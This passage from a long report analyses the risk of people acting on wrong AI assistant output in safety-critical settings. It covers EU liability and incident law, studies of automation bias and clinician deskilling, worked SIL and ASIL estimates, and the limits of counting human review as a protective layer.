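In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), the court rejected a claim by two people who needed liver transplants after eating wild mushrooms they had picked in reliance on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms*. The court compared an aeronautical chart to a compass, a technical tool that people use directly, and the mushroom guide to a book about how to use a compass. It feared that holding publishers strictly liable for ideas would deter them from publishing. It also suggested that software might count as a product if it fails to give the result it was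 designed for.

An AI assistant is used much like the chart when it gives a technician a number to enter, and is more like the book when it explains the principles of pressure relief. It sometimes does both in one answer. But the distinction between chart and book is about the freedom to publish and who should bear the cost of an accident, and has little to do with causation. The mushroom book and the chart caused harm through the same kind of path, so engineers have no reason to leave either out of an analysis.

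### Software as a product, information as an exception

The EU has rewritten the law that the court applied in *Krone*. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), numbered 2024/2853, classifies software as a product, including AI systems and software that people use over a network. According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* (2024), the new rules cover products that come onto the market after December 9, 2026. They can also cover an older assistant, because a substantial update counts as a new product.

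The directive covers medically recognized damage to psychological health, whereas the functional safety standards leave unclear whether such damage counts. The man's psychosis would count, and a depressive illness could too. Purely financial losses and discrimination do not count by themselves, and neither does damage to property used only for work. The owner of a burst industrial tank therefore could not claim for the tank, although an injured technician could claim for his injuries.

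The decisive passage for misleading output is in the directive's introduction, which states that information is not a product and that the rules should not apply to the content of digital files such as e-books. A developer could argue that a chatbot's answer is information, like the horseradish tip. An injured user could reply that the answer did not exist until the software ran, and that the directive treats software as a product because it can cause damage "through its execution". The user could add that the directive's definition of a product contains no exception for information.

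Both readings are possible, and courts have not yet chosen between them. The user's case is probably stronger if the information is part of a device. The directive gives live traffic data in a navigation system as an example of a product component. An in-car assistant that explains warning lights looks fairly similar, while a chatbot that answers questions about diet is closer to the newspaper.

If the output does count as part of a defective product, the European Parliament and Council directive treats decisions by third parties and victims differently, though neither breaks the causal chain. If the technician's wrong setting leads to an explosion that injures a colleague, the technician is a third party, and his mistake does not reduce what the developer owes the colleague. If the technician himself is injured, a court may reduce or refuse his compensation, but only if he was at fault,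 for example because he ignored the plate in front of him.

Warnings don't make an otherwise defective product safe under the directive, which limits how far a developer can rely on terms of use. The directive also makes it easier for injured people to prove their claims. Once a claim is plausible, the developer has to disclose relevant evidence, which might include a conversation log that the user no longer has. If proving the causal link is excessively difficult, for instance because it requires explaining how an AI system works internally, the claimant only has to show that the link is likely. The developer can then try to disprove it.

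### Incidents caused indirectly

The EU's AI Act covers harm that occurs through a human decision more explicitly than the liability directive does. It requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents, defined as those that "directly or indirectly" lead to outcomes such as death, serious harm to health, or serious damage to property. The definition also includes breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, so it could cover a wrongful arrest.

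In September 2025, the European Commission opened a consultation on draft guidance for reporting serious AI incidents (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) proposes that an incident is a cause of harm if the harm would not have occurred without it, or probably would not have. For example, an AI system is an indirect cause if it analyzes a medical image incorrectly and this leads a doctor to a wrong diagnosis or treatment that harms the patient. It is also an indirect cause if it wrongly rates someone as unreliable and a lender refuses them a loan as a result.

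The European Commission counts the AI's error as a cause in the first example, even though the doctor is a trained professional who is free to disagree with the AI. It also lists misclassifications among its examples of incidents and malfunctions without asking whether the system was working as designed.

The draft could undo some of this because it excludes incidents that are due to "wrong, unexpected use and unexpected errors by the system-users". A provider might argue that a doctor who accepts an obviously wrong result has made an unexpected error. Yet the guidance also covers reasonably foreseeable misuse, and people's tendency to trust machines is well known. An error that many competent users make can hardly be unexpected, so the effect of the exclusion will depend on how often people accept wrong output.

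The Commission planned for reporting to start in August 2026, but the EU has since postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). When the duties apply, a provider will normally have 15 days after learning of a serious incident to report it, or 10 days if someone has died. Safety engineers have so far lacked a regular record of accidents in which the AI gave a wrong answer and a person acted on it, and these reports could provide one.

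## How often people act on wrong AI output, and how to estimate the risk

The incident reports that the EU plans to collect will leave out wrong answers that people catch in time. To estimate the risk from an advisory system, engineers need to know what share of its wrong answers people act on, and they can't work that out from accident records alone.

Experiments can measure how often people act on wrong AI output. Most of them look for automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice despite conflicting evidence or to stop looking for other evidence. Aviation researchers described it first, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning. Many recent experiments test doctors, probably because researchers can present a case in writing and score the diagnosis.

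### Doctors who get wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes an experiment with 44 physicians recruited in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to judge their output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult or ignore ChatGPT's recommendations. A randomly chosen half got the recommendations unchanged. For the other half, the researchers put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

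Reviewers scored the physicians' diagnostic reasoning without knowing which group each physician was in. Physicians given correct advice averaged 84.9%, and those given some wrong advice averaged 73.3%. The top diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with correct advice and 76.1% in the other group, a gap of 18 points after statistical adjustment. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of the physicians in both groups consulted ChatGPT.

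Those averages cover all six cases, but only three came with wrong advice. If the groups did equally well on the other three, the gap on the cases with wrong advice was about twice as large, or roughly 37 points. The comparison group got correct advice on those cases, which may explain part of the gap, so the figure isn't the share of physicians who followed a wrong recommendation.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) measured this more directly in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. In their study, 46 physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions on skin disease. They answered each question alone, then saw an AI system's answer and the passages it cited from guidelines and a textbook. After rating whether each passage supported the AI's answer, they could change their own. The researchers planted no errors, so the wrong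 answers were the system's own.

The advice raised average accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. But in 48 of the 736 decisions, the physician was right at first and the AI was wrong, and the physician dropped the correct answer in 17 of those (35%).

Physicians gave up their own answer in 15 of 23 cases when they thought at least one cited passage supported the wrong answer, but in only 2 of 25 when they thought none did. A passage about the right disease or drug can easily seem to establish a wrong answer, even though no passage can actually do so.

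Chanda and colleagues don't regard this as blind deference, because the physicians rejected wrong advice about as often as they accepted correct advice that contradicted them. With only 23 cases, the true share of physicians who give in to a well-cited error could plausibly be anywhere from 47% to 83%. The researchers didn't vary the citations, so some of the difference may come from the errors themselves, since a subtle mistake is likely to be more convincing than a crude one, whatever the citations.

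Experience makes people less likely to act on wrong AI output, but not by enough to rely on. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

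There is only weak evidence that showing the AI's reasoning helps. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, physicians who had seen a misleading answer did no better after they also saw the model's reasoning. People defer more when an output is hard to check, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education. For example, a technician can check a pressure limit much more easily when the tank's plate is in front of them than when the tank is across the site.

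### The public asking about symptoms

The researchers wrote the questions in the experiments on doctors, but in ordinary use the person asking decides what to tell the AI, which causes additional errors.

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, ran an experiment with 1,298 people in the UK. Each participant read descriptions of a patient's symptoms, then decided which conditions might explain them and what care the patient needed, on a five-step scale from self-care to an ambulance. Three groups used a language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). A fourth group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine.

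| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, given the full description | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | below 34.5% | below 44.2% |

The people without a language model named relevant conditions more often than those with one, and the two groups did about equally well at choosing the level of care.

In 16 of 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, the user's first message left out something the model needed. The models mentioned a relevant medical condition in about two-thirds to three-quarters of conversations, but users often didn't include it in their final answer. Of the conditions the models suggested, 34% were relevant, compared with 38.7% of those the users finally listed, so users were hardly able to tell good suggestions from bad ones.

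In the most alarming case, two users described the symptoms of a brain hemorrhage to the model in very similar words. One got advice to seek emergency care, and the other got advice to lie down in a dark room.

The trial's results don't include how often people acted on wrong advice, so engineers can't use them directly in a risk estimate. They do show that engineers can't take the error rate from a test of the model alone. Replacing the human participants with simulated users didn't work either, because the simulated users scored higher and their results in a given scenario did little to predict how real people would do in it.

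Bean and colleagues collected their data in the autumn of 2024, and today's models have far more medical knowledge than the three they tested. A better model could also prompt the user for the missing symptom. A new trial would be needed to test whether people would then make better decisions.

### Advice to plant operators

For industrial plants, two papers from 2026 test the AI's side of the problem but not the operator's.

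*ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to judge the advice a language model gives when something goes wrong in a plant, with the recommended action judged separately from the diagnosis. A model might correctly diagnose a loss of cooling in a chemical reactor and still recommend a step that relies on a suspect flow meter or skips a required check. Another might misdiagnose the cause but sensibly advise the operator to hold and call a supervisor.

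The framework puts each recommendation through five tests in turn:

1. Is the record of the advice complete?
2. Does valid evidence support the advice?
3. Does it address the hazard?
4. Do the procedures and the AI's authority allow the action?
5. Would the plant stay within safe limits afterwards?

A recommendation that fails any one of them is ruled out, however good it is otherwise. Misra and colleagues have built versions for a reactor and a distillation column, but they report no scores for any model. They also acknowledge that automation bias and alarm fatigue need studies with real operators.

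Their distinction still matters for a risk estimate. Engineers need to know how often the AI recommends something dangerous, which may be more or less often than it gets a fact wrong.

Taukoor, Wang and Shankararaman (2026), in *The Limit Is in the Input, Not the Model*, asked language models whether an industrial controller should carry out a typed command. "Set machine speed to 100 RPM" is safe when nobody is near the machine but dangerous when someone has interrupted the light beam that guards it. They tested four fairly small open models on 15 such commands, once with the machine in a safe state and once in an unsafe one. A model got credit for a command only if both answers were right.

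When the models weren't given the state of the machine, none got more than one of the 15 right. One model allowed everything and another refused everything. With it, the scores were 13, 11, 4 and 0. A simple program that applied the safety rules got all 15 right, though the same rules had defined the right answers.

The better models mostly lacked information they needed. An assistant with no access to a valve's current state may likewise give a confident answer when a technician asks whether it is safe to open the valve.

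### A worked estimate with invented figures

Suppose a plant gives its staff an assistant for safety-relevant questions. All the figures in this example are invented.

| Step | Assumption | Result per year |
|---|---|---|
| Staff ask safety-relevant questions | 200 a year | 200 questions |
| Some answers are dangerously wrong | 0.5% | 1 dangerous answer |
| Staff act on a dangerous answer | 60% | 0.6 dangerous actions |
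| The action injures someone | 10% | 0.06 injuries |

The plant would expect about 0.06 injuries a year, or one every 17 years. If it will tolerate only 0.001 a year, or one every 1,000 years, it has to reduce the risk by a factor of 0.06/0.001 = 60. That is in the SIL 1 band, which covers factors above 10 and up to 100. The plant therefore needs a protective function that fails on no more than one in 60 dangerous answers, such as a controller that rejects unsafe settings.

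If the plant's managers instead assume that their staff are careful and act on only 10% of dangerous answers, the expected number of injuries falls to 0.01 a year and the required factor falls to 10. A factor of 10 or less is below the SIL scale, so the managers' assumption about their staff determines whether the protection needs a SIL. HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, notes that engineers commonly call functions below the scale "sub-SIL".

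The experiments suggest how optimistic 10% is. With the other figures unchanged, the required factor happens to equal the percentage of dangerous answers that people act on:

| Share of dangerous answers acted on | Basis | Required factor |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | Chanda and colleagues, no citation seemed to support the error | 8 |
| 10% | the managers' assumption | 10 |
| 35% | Chanda and colleagues, all wrong answers against a correct first choice | 35 |
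| 60% | the invented example | 60 |
| 65% | Chanda and colleagues, a citation seemed to support the error | 65 |
| 100% | no credit for the user's judgment | 100 |

The physicians in that study had also committed to an answer before they saw the AI's. A technician who asks for a pressure limit he doesn't know has nothing to compare the answer with, so he will probably act on more errors than the physicians did.

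When analysts can't estimate a probability, the guidance for laboratory tests allows them to assume the worst case. A cautious plant could do the same and assume that staff act on every dangerous answer. The required factor would rise from 60 to 100, which is still just within SIL 1. The plant loses little by making this assumption, whereas assuming that staff act on only 10% of dangerous answers could leave it with a sixth of the protection it needs.

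The other inputs are easier to measure, at least in principle. The plant can count questions from the assistant's logs. To estimate the error rate, it can ask the assistant test questions and check the answers against the plant's documents. If none of the answers is dangerous, the plant can be 95% confident that the true rate of dangerous answers is below about three divided by the number of test questions. Supporting the figure of 0.5% would therefore take 600 questions without a dangerous answer.

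Improving the assistant until it needs no separate check would be much harder than adding one. The rate of dangerous answers would have to fall by a factor of 60, to one in 12,000, and confirming that would take about 36,000 questions without a dangerous answer. A separate check has to catch only 59 of every 60 dangerous answers, and the plant could test this with about 180 deliberately wrong answers if they resemble the assistant's real mistakes.

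The example is also a borderline case, because dangerous answers call on the protection about once a year, the highest rate that counts as "low demand". If staff asked 400 questions a year, the protection would be in "high demand", and engineers would have to measure its failures per hour.

### Why a human check isn't an independent barrier

The cheapest protection seems to be a second person who reviews each answer before anyone acts on it. Plants already rely on people to respond to alarms, and regulators let them claim a modest risk reduction for it. HSE typically assumes that an operator in a well-designed system fails to take the right action one time in 10. With exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training, that may fall to one in 100 at best.

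Most plants can't easily claim the better figure. Under HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, a plant can claim that an alarm and the operator who responds to it reduce risk by a factor of up to 10. If the plant claims more, the whole chain from the sensor to the valve becomes a safety instrumented system and has to meet the corresponding standard. In Human Factors 101's *Alarm management*, a former HSE inspector takes the stricter view that major hazard safety must not depend on a human response to an alarm.

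If a reviewer of AI answers earned the usual factor of 10, the plant in the example would need only a further factor of six. But that credit is meant for situations where the fault doesn't influence the person responding to it. For example, an outlet valve closes by mistake and the pressure in the tank rises. A separate sensor sets off an alarm, and the operator follows a written instruction to close the inlet. The faulty valve doesn't affect what the sensor shows or what the operator believes.

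A wrong AI answer does have that influence. The answer of 25 bar creates the danger and also gives the reviewer a reason to believe that 25 bar is the right setting, just when the reviewer most needs to be suspicious.

Process engineers count a safeguard as an independent protection layer only if whatever started the accident can't also disable the safeguard. Beedle (2020) applies this rule to a vessel that could burst if it overfills. Beedle credits an alarm from the vessel's level controller as protection against one cause of overfilling, with a probability of 0.1 that the operator fails to respond. The alarm gets no credit for another cause because it isn't independent of that cause, even though the operator is equally competent in both cases.

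HSE has rejected credit for operators on the same grounds. In *HSE Experience of Incorporating Human Reliability into LOPA and SIL Analysis*, Chambers (2016) explains that the regulator would not accept a claim for an operator who relied on the ordinary control system's own sensor and display. Chambers helped to assess fuel depots after the 2005 explosion at Buncefield, north of London, where a tank had overflowed while its gauge was stuck and staff's screens showed a steady level. Before the accident, the depots relied on operators both to control tank filling and to reduce its risk. Afterwards, they added a final electromechanical layer of protection.

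Bridges, Dowell and Massello (2026), in *Human Response IPLs and Human Error Prevention IPLs (beyond administrative controls)*, add that a plant can't count on the operator who made an error to correct it later, because whatever caused the error may still be there. Their list of causes includes faulty instructions and lack of knowledge. For example, a technician who has entered 25 bar on the assistant's advice still has the same wrong belief an hour later.

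In the study by Chanda and colleagues, physicians missed 8% of the AI's errors when the citations looked poor, close to the one in 10 that HSE assumes for an operator. The same physicians missed 65% when the citations looked good. Someone who tested reviewers only with crude errors would greatly overestimate the protection they provide.

Suppose reviewers read the plate on the tank half the time, and miss one wrong answer in 20 when they do. The other half of the time they ask the same assistant again and miss every wrong answer. Overall they miss 0.5 × 1/20 + 0.5 × 1, or about 53%, of wrong answers. The check therefore reduces the risk by a factor of less than two, compared with a factor of 20 if reviewers always read the plate.

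Bridges and colleagues also give conditions for assuming, without further calculation, that an operator fails only one time in 10. The operator must have at least 15 minutes to detect the problem, diagnose it and act. He must also have clear criteria and written instructions, the response must not involve several people, and he must be able to see that it is working. The technician has plenty of time, but nothing prompts him to doubt the setting, and a wrong setting looks no different from a right one until the pressure rises. Britain's refinery industry has its own list of requirements for counting an operator as part of a SIL 1 function against tank overfilling. Derbyshire (2023) notes in *The use of an Operator as a SIL1 component* that the list covers system architecture and communication as well as human factors and alarms.

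Reviewing AI output is also a less well-defined task than responding to an alarm. In *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a report for Britain's nuclear regulator, Adelard expects that operators may have to recognize an AI system's faults as they emerge. No written instruction can list every form a wrong answer might take.

A human check could still receive credit if it used a separate source of information. The plant might require a second technician to read the limit from the plate and write it down before seeing the assistant's answer. A controller could then reject any setting that doesn't match. The plant could also occasionally insert wrong answers to measure how many the technician catches, similar to the drills Bridges and colleagues recommend for alarm responses.

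Other AI models may provide some of that independence. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's average accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic-light signal based on ratings from three models of different families. This half scored 7.6 points higher than the others. The result is encouraging, but because the same physicians saw both the signal and the benchmark figure, we can't tell how much each contributed.

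### When the driver is the one misled

In ISO 26262, engineers rate controllability by the share of drivers or other road users who could avoid the harm. As a guide, they choose class C1 if at least 99% could, C2 if at least 90% but fewer than 99% could, and C3 if fewer than 90% could.

Suppose a car's cruise control keeps its distance from moving vehicles but doesn't brake for stationary ones. A driver asks the in-car assistant whether the cruise control will stop for a traffic jam, and the assistant wrongly says yes. Later the car approaches the back of a jam on a highway.

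A driver who knows the system's limits sees the stopped cars and brakes, which might justify C1. The misled driver also sees them but waits for the car to brake. At 100 km/h, the car travels 28 meters each second. Many drivers would realize too late that it wasn't going to brake, so engineers would probably have to choose C3. With the highest severity class, S3, and the second-highest exposure class, E3, changing C1 to C3 raises the result from ASIL A to ASIL C.

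The rating worsens because controllability depends on the driver noticing that something is wrong. A driver whose brakes pull to one side can feel the problem and steer against it. A driver misled by the assistant has no such warning, because everything they see fits the false information until the last moment. The people in the stationary cars can do little to help.

A carmaker that wanted to claim C2 anyway would need evidence from drivers who had received the wrong answer, which it could collect in a simulator. If 29 drivers in a row avoided the crash, the carmaker could be 95% confident that at least 90% of such drivers would. Supporting C1 would take about 300 in a row. In Chanda and colleagues' study, physicians kept a correct answer despite wrong advice only 65% of the time. That rate would fall well short of C2, although physicians with time to think are a poor substitute for drivers.

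### What the estimate leaves out

An error rate such as 0.5% applies only to the questions and model version tested. Chanda and colleagues ran their system with five language models. On the multiple-choice questions, it gave wrong answers 7% of the time with GPT-5 and 14.5% with the smaller Gemma 3. On open questions from recent case reports, the rates were 19.5% and 39.8%. These figures cover only the questions for which the system classified its evidence as sufficient, fewer than half of the total. A plant would have to repeat its tests whenever the supplier changed the model, and its staff might not hear about the change.

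The estimate also assumes that dangerous answers occur at random, like the failures of a worn valve, but wrong answers from AI are often systematic. Two of the models Taukoor and colleagues tested gave the same verdict almost every time the researchers repeated a question, so asking again would not have exposed an error.

Systematic errors make averages misleading. Suppose 20 plants use the same assistant, and it always gives the wrong limit for one model of tank. Only one plant has that model, and its staff ask about it 20 times a year. The average is still one dangerous answer per plant per year, but that plant gets all 20 and the others get none. If the other figures in the example stay the same, that plant should expect 1.2 injuries a year and needs to reduce its risk by a factor of 1,200, rather than the factor of 60 calculated from the average. However, because the assistant repeats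 the same error, every plant can guard against it once somebody reports it.

The experiments may also understate how far people trust an assistant that is usually right. In the trial in Pakistan, half of the cases in one group came with wrong advice, and in the mammogram study 12 of the last 40 suggestions were wrong. In the invented example, only one answer in 200 is dangerous. Staff could go a year without seeing a mistake, so even without any loss of skill, they would have little reason to look for the next one. On the other hand, the physicians worked on paper cases, and people may take more care when a mistake could hurt someone.

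The largest gap in the estimate is questions the assistant was never meant to answer, because the 200 questions a year include only those the plant planned for. If staff also ask 50 questions a year about solvents, lifting gear or first aid, and 5% of the answers are dangerously wrong, that adds 2.5 dangerous answers a year to the one in the estimate. The plant can find these questions in its own assistant's logs, then block the topics or add them to the analysis. But it has no logs for the chatbots on employees' phones, so it can't count the questions employees ask them.

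## Slow damage to people's knowledge and judgement

An AI assistant that never gives a wrong answer can still make a plant less safe if technicians stop reading the plates on the tanks. To study this kind of epistemic hazard, researchers have to test what people can do without AI, before and after months of working with it. They can't study it by inserting errors into the AI's output, as they do for automation bias.

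### Colonoscopies with the AI switched off

During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the large intestine for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one, and higher rates are associated with fewer cancers later. Some clinics now use AI that marks possible growths on the screen as the camera moves.

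Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that began using such a system at the end of 2021. The clinics were part of a trial that ran the AI only on some days, so the same doctors kept doing examinations without it. In the three months or so before the system arrived, the doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months after, they found them in 22.4% of the 648 patients they examined without AI, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

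The AI was off during these examinations, so it can't have misled anyone in them. When it was on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients. Anyone who looked only at the later months would conclude that the AI helped, although the doctors had apparently done at least as well before they had it. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that some randomized trials exaggerate the benefit of AI in the same way, because doctors in the comparison group often use AI on other patients.

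The study has serious weaknesses. It had no comparison clinics that never used AI. The number of examinations also rose from 795 to 1,382, mainly because Poland suspended its national screening program and the clinics took more patients from their waiting lists. The doctors may have hurried, and the researchers had no record of how long they spent looking. The clinic with the highest initial rate, 39.7%, had the largest fall, which could partly be a return to normal after an unusually good period. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, cautions against concluding that AI alone caused the decline.

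The doctors also probably didn't lose a skill. All 19 had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged 28 years of experience, which three months would hardly erase. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated and less focused without it. If so, their performance might recover once the AI is gone.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), a Norwegian trial, followed 13 doctors before they had AI, while they used it, and after it was removed. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) tracked a Japanese hospital for three years, with AI in half of the examination rooms.

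| Study | Examinations without AI | Share in which doctors found a growth |
|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues | before the AI arrived, then on days without it | fell from 28.4% to 22.4% |
| Pedersen and colleagues | before the AI arrived, then after its removal | experienced doctors 28.3%, then 27.2%; inexperienced doctors 31.9%, then 36.3% |
| Okumura and colleagues | in rooms without AI, over three years | no decline |

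The Norwegian figures count polyps of at least 5 mm, and neither change is statistically significant. Pedersen and colleagues think the Polish effect may last only while doctors are still using AI on other patients. But doctors at the Japanese hospital were also still using AI on other patients, and their detection did not fall. The Norwegian trial doesn't rule out a loss, because its confidence interval for experienced doctors includes a fall of about five percentage points.

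The October 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* classes the Polish result as a "signal", its label for findings from a single study or from designs open to confounding. That seems right. Loss of unaided performance is a reasonable concern, but nobody knows how large the loss is or how long it lasts.

Even a real loss of skill may be acceptable. In a letter with the same title as the Polish study it discusses, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) distinguish automation bias from "skill reallocation", in which a tool reliably takes over part of a task, so people practice that part less and put their attention elsewhere. Van de Sande and colleagues consider this unsafe only if the hospital fails to preserve the abilities it needs when the AI is absent or misleading.

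The overall effect therefore depends on how often the AI is absent. Suppose, with invented figures, that AI raises a clinic's detection rate from 30% to 35% but lowers the rate without it to 24%. The clinic gains 5 percentage points in examinations with AI and loses 6 in the others, so its overall detection rate rises if the AI runs in more than 6 out of 11 examinations, or about 55%. This averaging doesn't suit an emergency skill, because people need it precisely when the AI has failed.

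### Hazard analyses that start from an AI's list

Safety engineers have begun to use AI in their analyses, and a danger that an analysis misses gets no protection. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) gives the example of a robot that cares for elderly people at home. An AI that learned from general robotics texts might list mechanical failures and collisions but leave out the danger to a resident with dementia who doesn't react to a warning signal. Because every item on the list is correct, an engineer who reviews it may approve them all and never think of the resident.

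Siddique calls this narrowing of people's thinking the "competence shadow" and attributes it to four mechanisms. The numbers in the table are assumptions chosen to be plausible, and nobody has measured them in safety engineering.

| Mechanism | What happens | Assumed share of ability that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Framing | The AI's categories shape which dangers engineers think of | 0.8 |
| Attention | Engineers check the items on the list instead of looking for missing ones | 0.3 |
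| Confidence | Engineers drop their own findings if the AI didn't have them | 0.7 |
| Time pressure | Managers see how fast the AI is and shorten the schedule | 0.6 |

Siddique multiplies these shares, which leaves about 10% of the engineer's ability to find what the AI missed. If an engineer working alone finds 85% of the hazards and the AI finds 65%, the engineer reviewing the AI's list finds only about 9% (0.10 × 0.85) of the hazards missing from it. Together they find 68% of all the hazards (0.65 + 0.35 × 0.09), less than the 85% the engineer finds alone.

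On the same assumptions, other ways of working do better:

| Way of working | Siddique's estimate of hazards found |
|---|---|
| The AI drafts and an engineer reviews | 68% |
| An engineer does the analysis and the AI only formats and cross-references it | 84% |
| Three engineers and the AI work separately, then combine their lists | 88% |
| An engineer finishes an analysis, then the AI looks for gaps | 90% |

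These figures aren't a fair comparison. The 88% is for three engineers and the 68% for one. With three reviewers, Siddique's formula gives 73% for the AI's draft. The calculation also cuts the available time by 40% only when the AI drafts first. If managers make the same cut when the engineer goes first, the engineer finds 51% alone and 67% with the AI's additions, so the advantage disappears. A company that changes the order of work but still shortens the schedule may therefore gain nothing.

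Some experimental evidence from outside engineering supports the idea behind the model. Siddique cites a field experiment with 758 consultants in which AI assistance lowered performance by 19 percentage points on tasks beyond the AI's abilities. In hazard analysis, researchers have mostly measured how the AI performs on its own.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SAFARI*, built a test from 3,000 hazard analysis cases that certified engineers had written for the car industry. In every case, a car produces drive force when it shouldn't, but the traffic situation varies. Nine language models, including GPT-5.5, had to describe the danger in each case and rate its severity, exposure and controllability, which together determine the ASIL.

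The models usually identified the people at risk, but their ratings were poor. GPT-5.5 had the best ASIL score, 0.261 out of 1 on a measure that weights rare and common levels equally, and chose the right level in 41.5% of cases. A short set of fixed rules scored 0.171 and beat 5 of the 18 combinations of model and prompt. Asking the models to write out their reasoning made one dangerous error more common. They rated 41.0% of the cases that needed an ASIL as needing none, up from 14.9%.

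In one case, a pedestrian or cyclist crosses 33 meters ahead of a car that is already slowing down. The engineers rated it ASIL B because they judged that nearly all drivers could avoid a collision, but a model judged the situation hard to control and rated it ASIL D. An engineer could check the rating and notice this error, but a missing hazard is harder to notice. Wu and colleagues didn't test for missing hazards, since they gave the models the malfunction and the situation at the start.

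Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, looked at the analysis tool itself as a source of danger. They built a tool that uses language models to carry out STPA, then had it analyze its own design. Their own analysis of the design had produced 29 principles, of which 21 concern what the tool writes, such as making every safety constraint testable, and 8 concern how it operates, such as logging every query to the model. With Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4, the tool's analysis covered 18 of the 21 and all 8. With a weaker pair of models, it covered 12 of the 21 and 3 of the 8.

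This is less impressive than it sounds, because the models had all 29 principles in their prompt. In one run without the principles, the weaker pair still covered 6 of the 8, so the models can find some of these problems on their own. But a keyword search determined what counted as covered, and longer analyses tended to score higher. No human experts did the same task for comparison.

None of the eight operating principles deals with an engineer whose attention has narrowed. Two come closer, because they have the tool ask the engineer what it may have missed, but Tetteh and colleagues didn't test whether engineers then find more omissions. The tool also fills in an entry for every combination of controller, action and type of unsafe control, which prevents some omissions. But a table with no empty cells looks complete, so an engineer may be less likely to wonder whether a whole controller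 is missing.

The missing experiment is fairly simple. Researchers could take a system whose hazards are well known from past accidents, randomly assign engineers to the different ways of working, and count how many of those hazards each group finds.

### Rules for tools that can mislead engineers

Functional safety already has rules for software tools that could lead engineers into error. IEC covers tools for developing and configuring a safety-related system as well as the system's own software. Its current edition sorts them into three classes, and UL (2024), a certification company, gives examples such as these for the first two:

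| Class | What the tool can do to the safety software | Example |
|---|---|---|
| T1 | contributes nothing to the code | text editor, requirements tool that generates no code |
| T2 | can fail to reveal a defect but can't create one | tool that measures test coverage |
| T3 | can put a defect into the code | compiler |

The standard classifies tools by their distance from the code, which is a poor guide to the harm a hazard analysis tool can do. An assistant that drafts hazard analyses generates no code, so it would probably belong in T1 with text editors. The standard requires an assessment of how much engineers rely on a tool only if the tool is in T2 or T3. But if the assistant causes engineers to overlook a danger, they will not specify a safety function for it, and testing the code against the specification will not reveal the omission.

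ISO 26262 comes closer. Engineers first decide whether an error in the tool could lead to a violation of a safety requirement. According to Analog Devices' *ISO 26262 essentials ensuring confidence in your software tools*, they may answer "no" only if they can argue that the possibility doesn't exist. They then judge how likely they are to prevent or detect the error. The two answers give a tool confidence level (TCL):

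| Could an error violate a safety requirement? | High confidence in detection | Medium confidence | Low confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | TCL1 | TCL1 | TCL1 |
| Yes | TCL1 | TCL2 | TCL3 |

A tool at TCL1 needs no further qualification. At the other levels, engineers must show that the tool is fit for its purpose, for example by testing it. Siemens stresses that the level depends on how engineers use the tool as well as the tool itself, so the same assistant could be at TCL1 in one company and TCL3 in another.

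For an AI assistant, however, the detection rating is easy to get wrong. A team could argue that an experienced engineer reviews every line, claim high confidence that errors will be caught, and reach TCL1 without having to qualify the tool. This assumes the reviewer's ability is fixed, but the AI's draft may lower it. A list of hazards that is correct but incomplete may not even count as a tool error. Siddique raises the same objection to the draft rules for AI tools in ISO/IEC TS 22440, which also focus on whether people can catch incorrect output.

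A modest change could fix the ISO 26262 method. The team would give its reviewers AI drafts with known hazards removed, count how many hazards they put back, and base the detection rating on the result. That would test the tool and its user together. It would also take more work than testing the tool once, because the result would apply only to reviewers with similar training and enough time.

### Effects across a population

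A company can test its own engineers, but some effects appear only when very many people rely on the same few AI systems.

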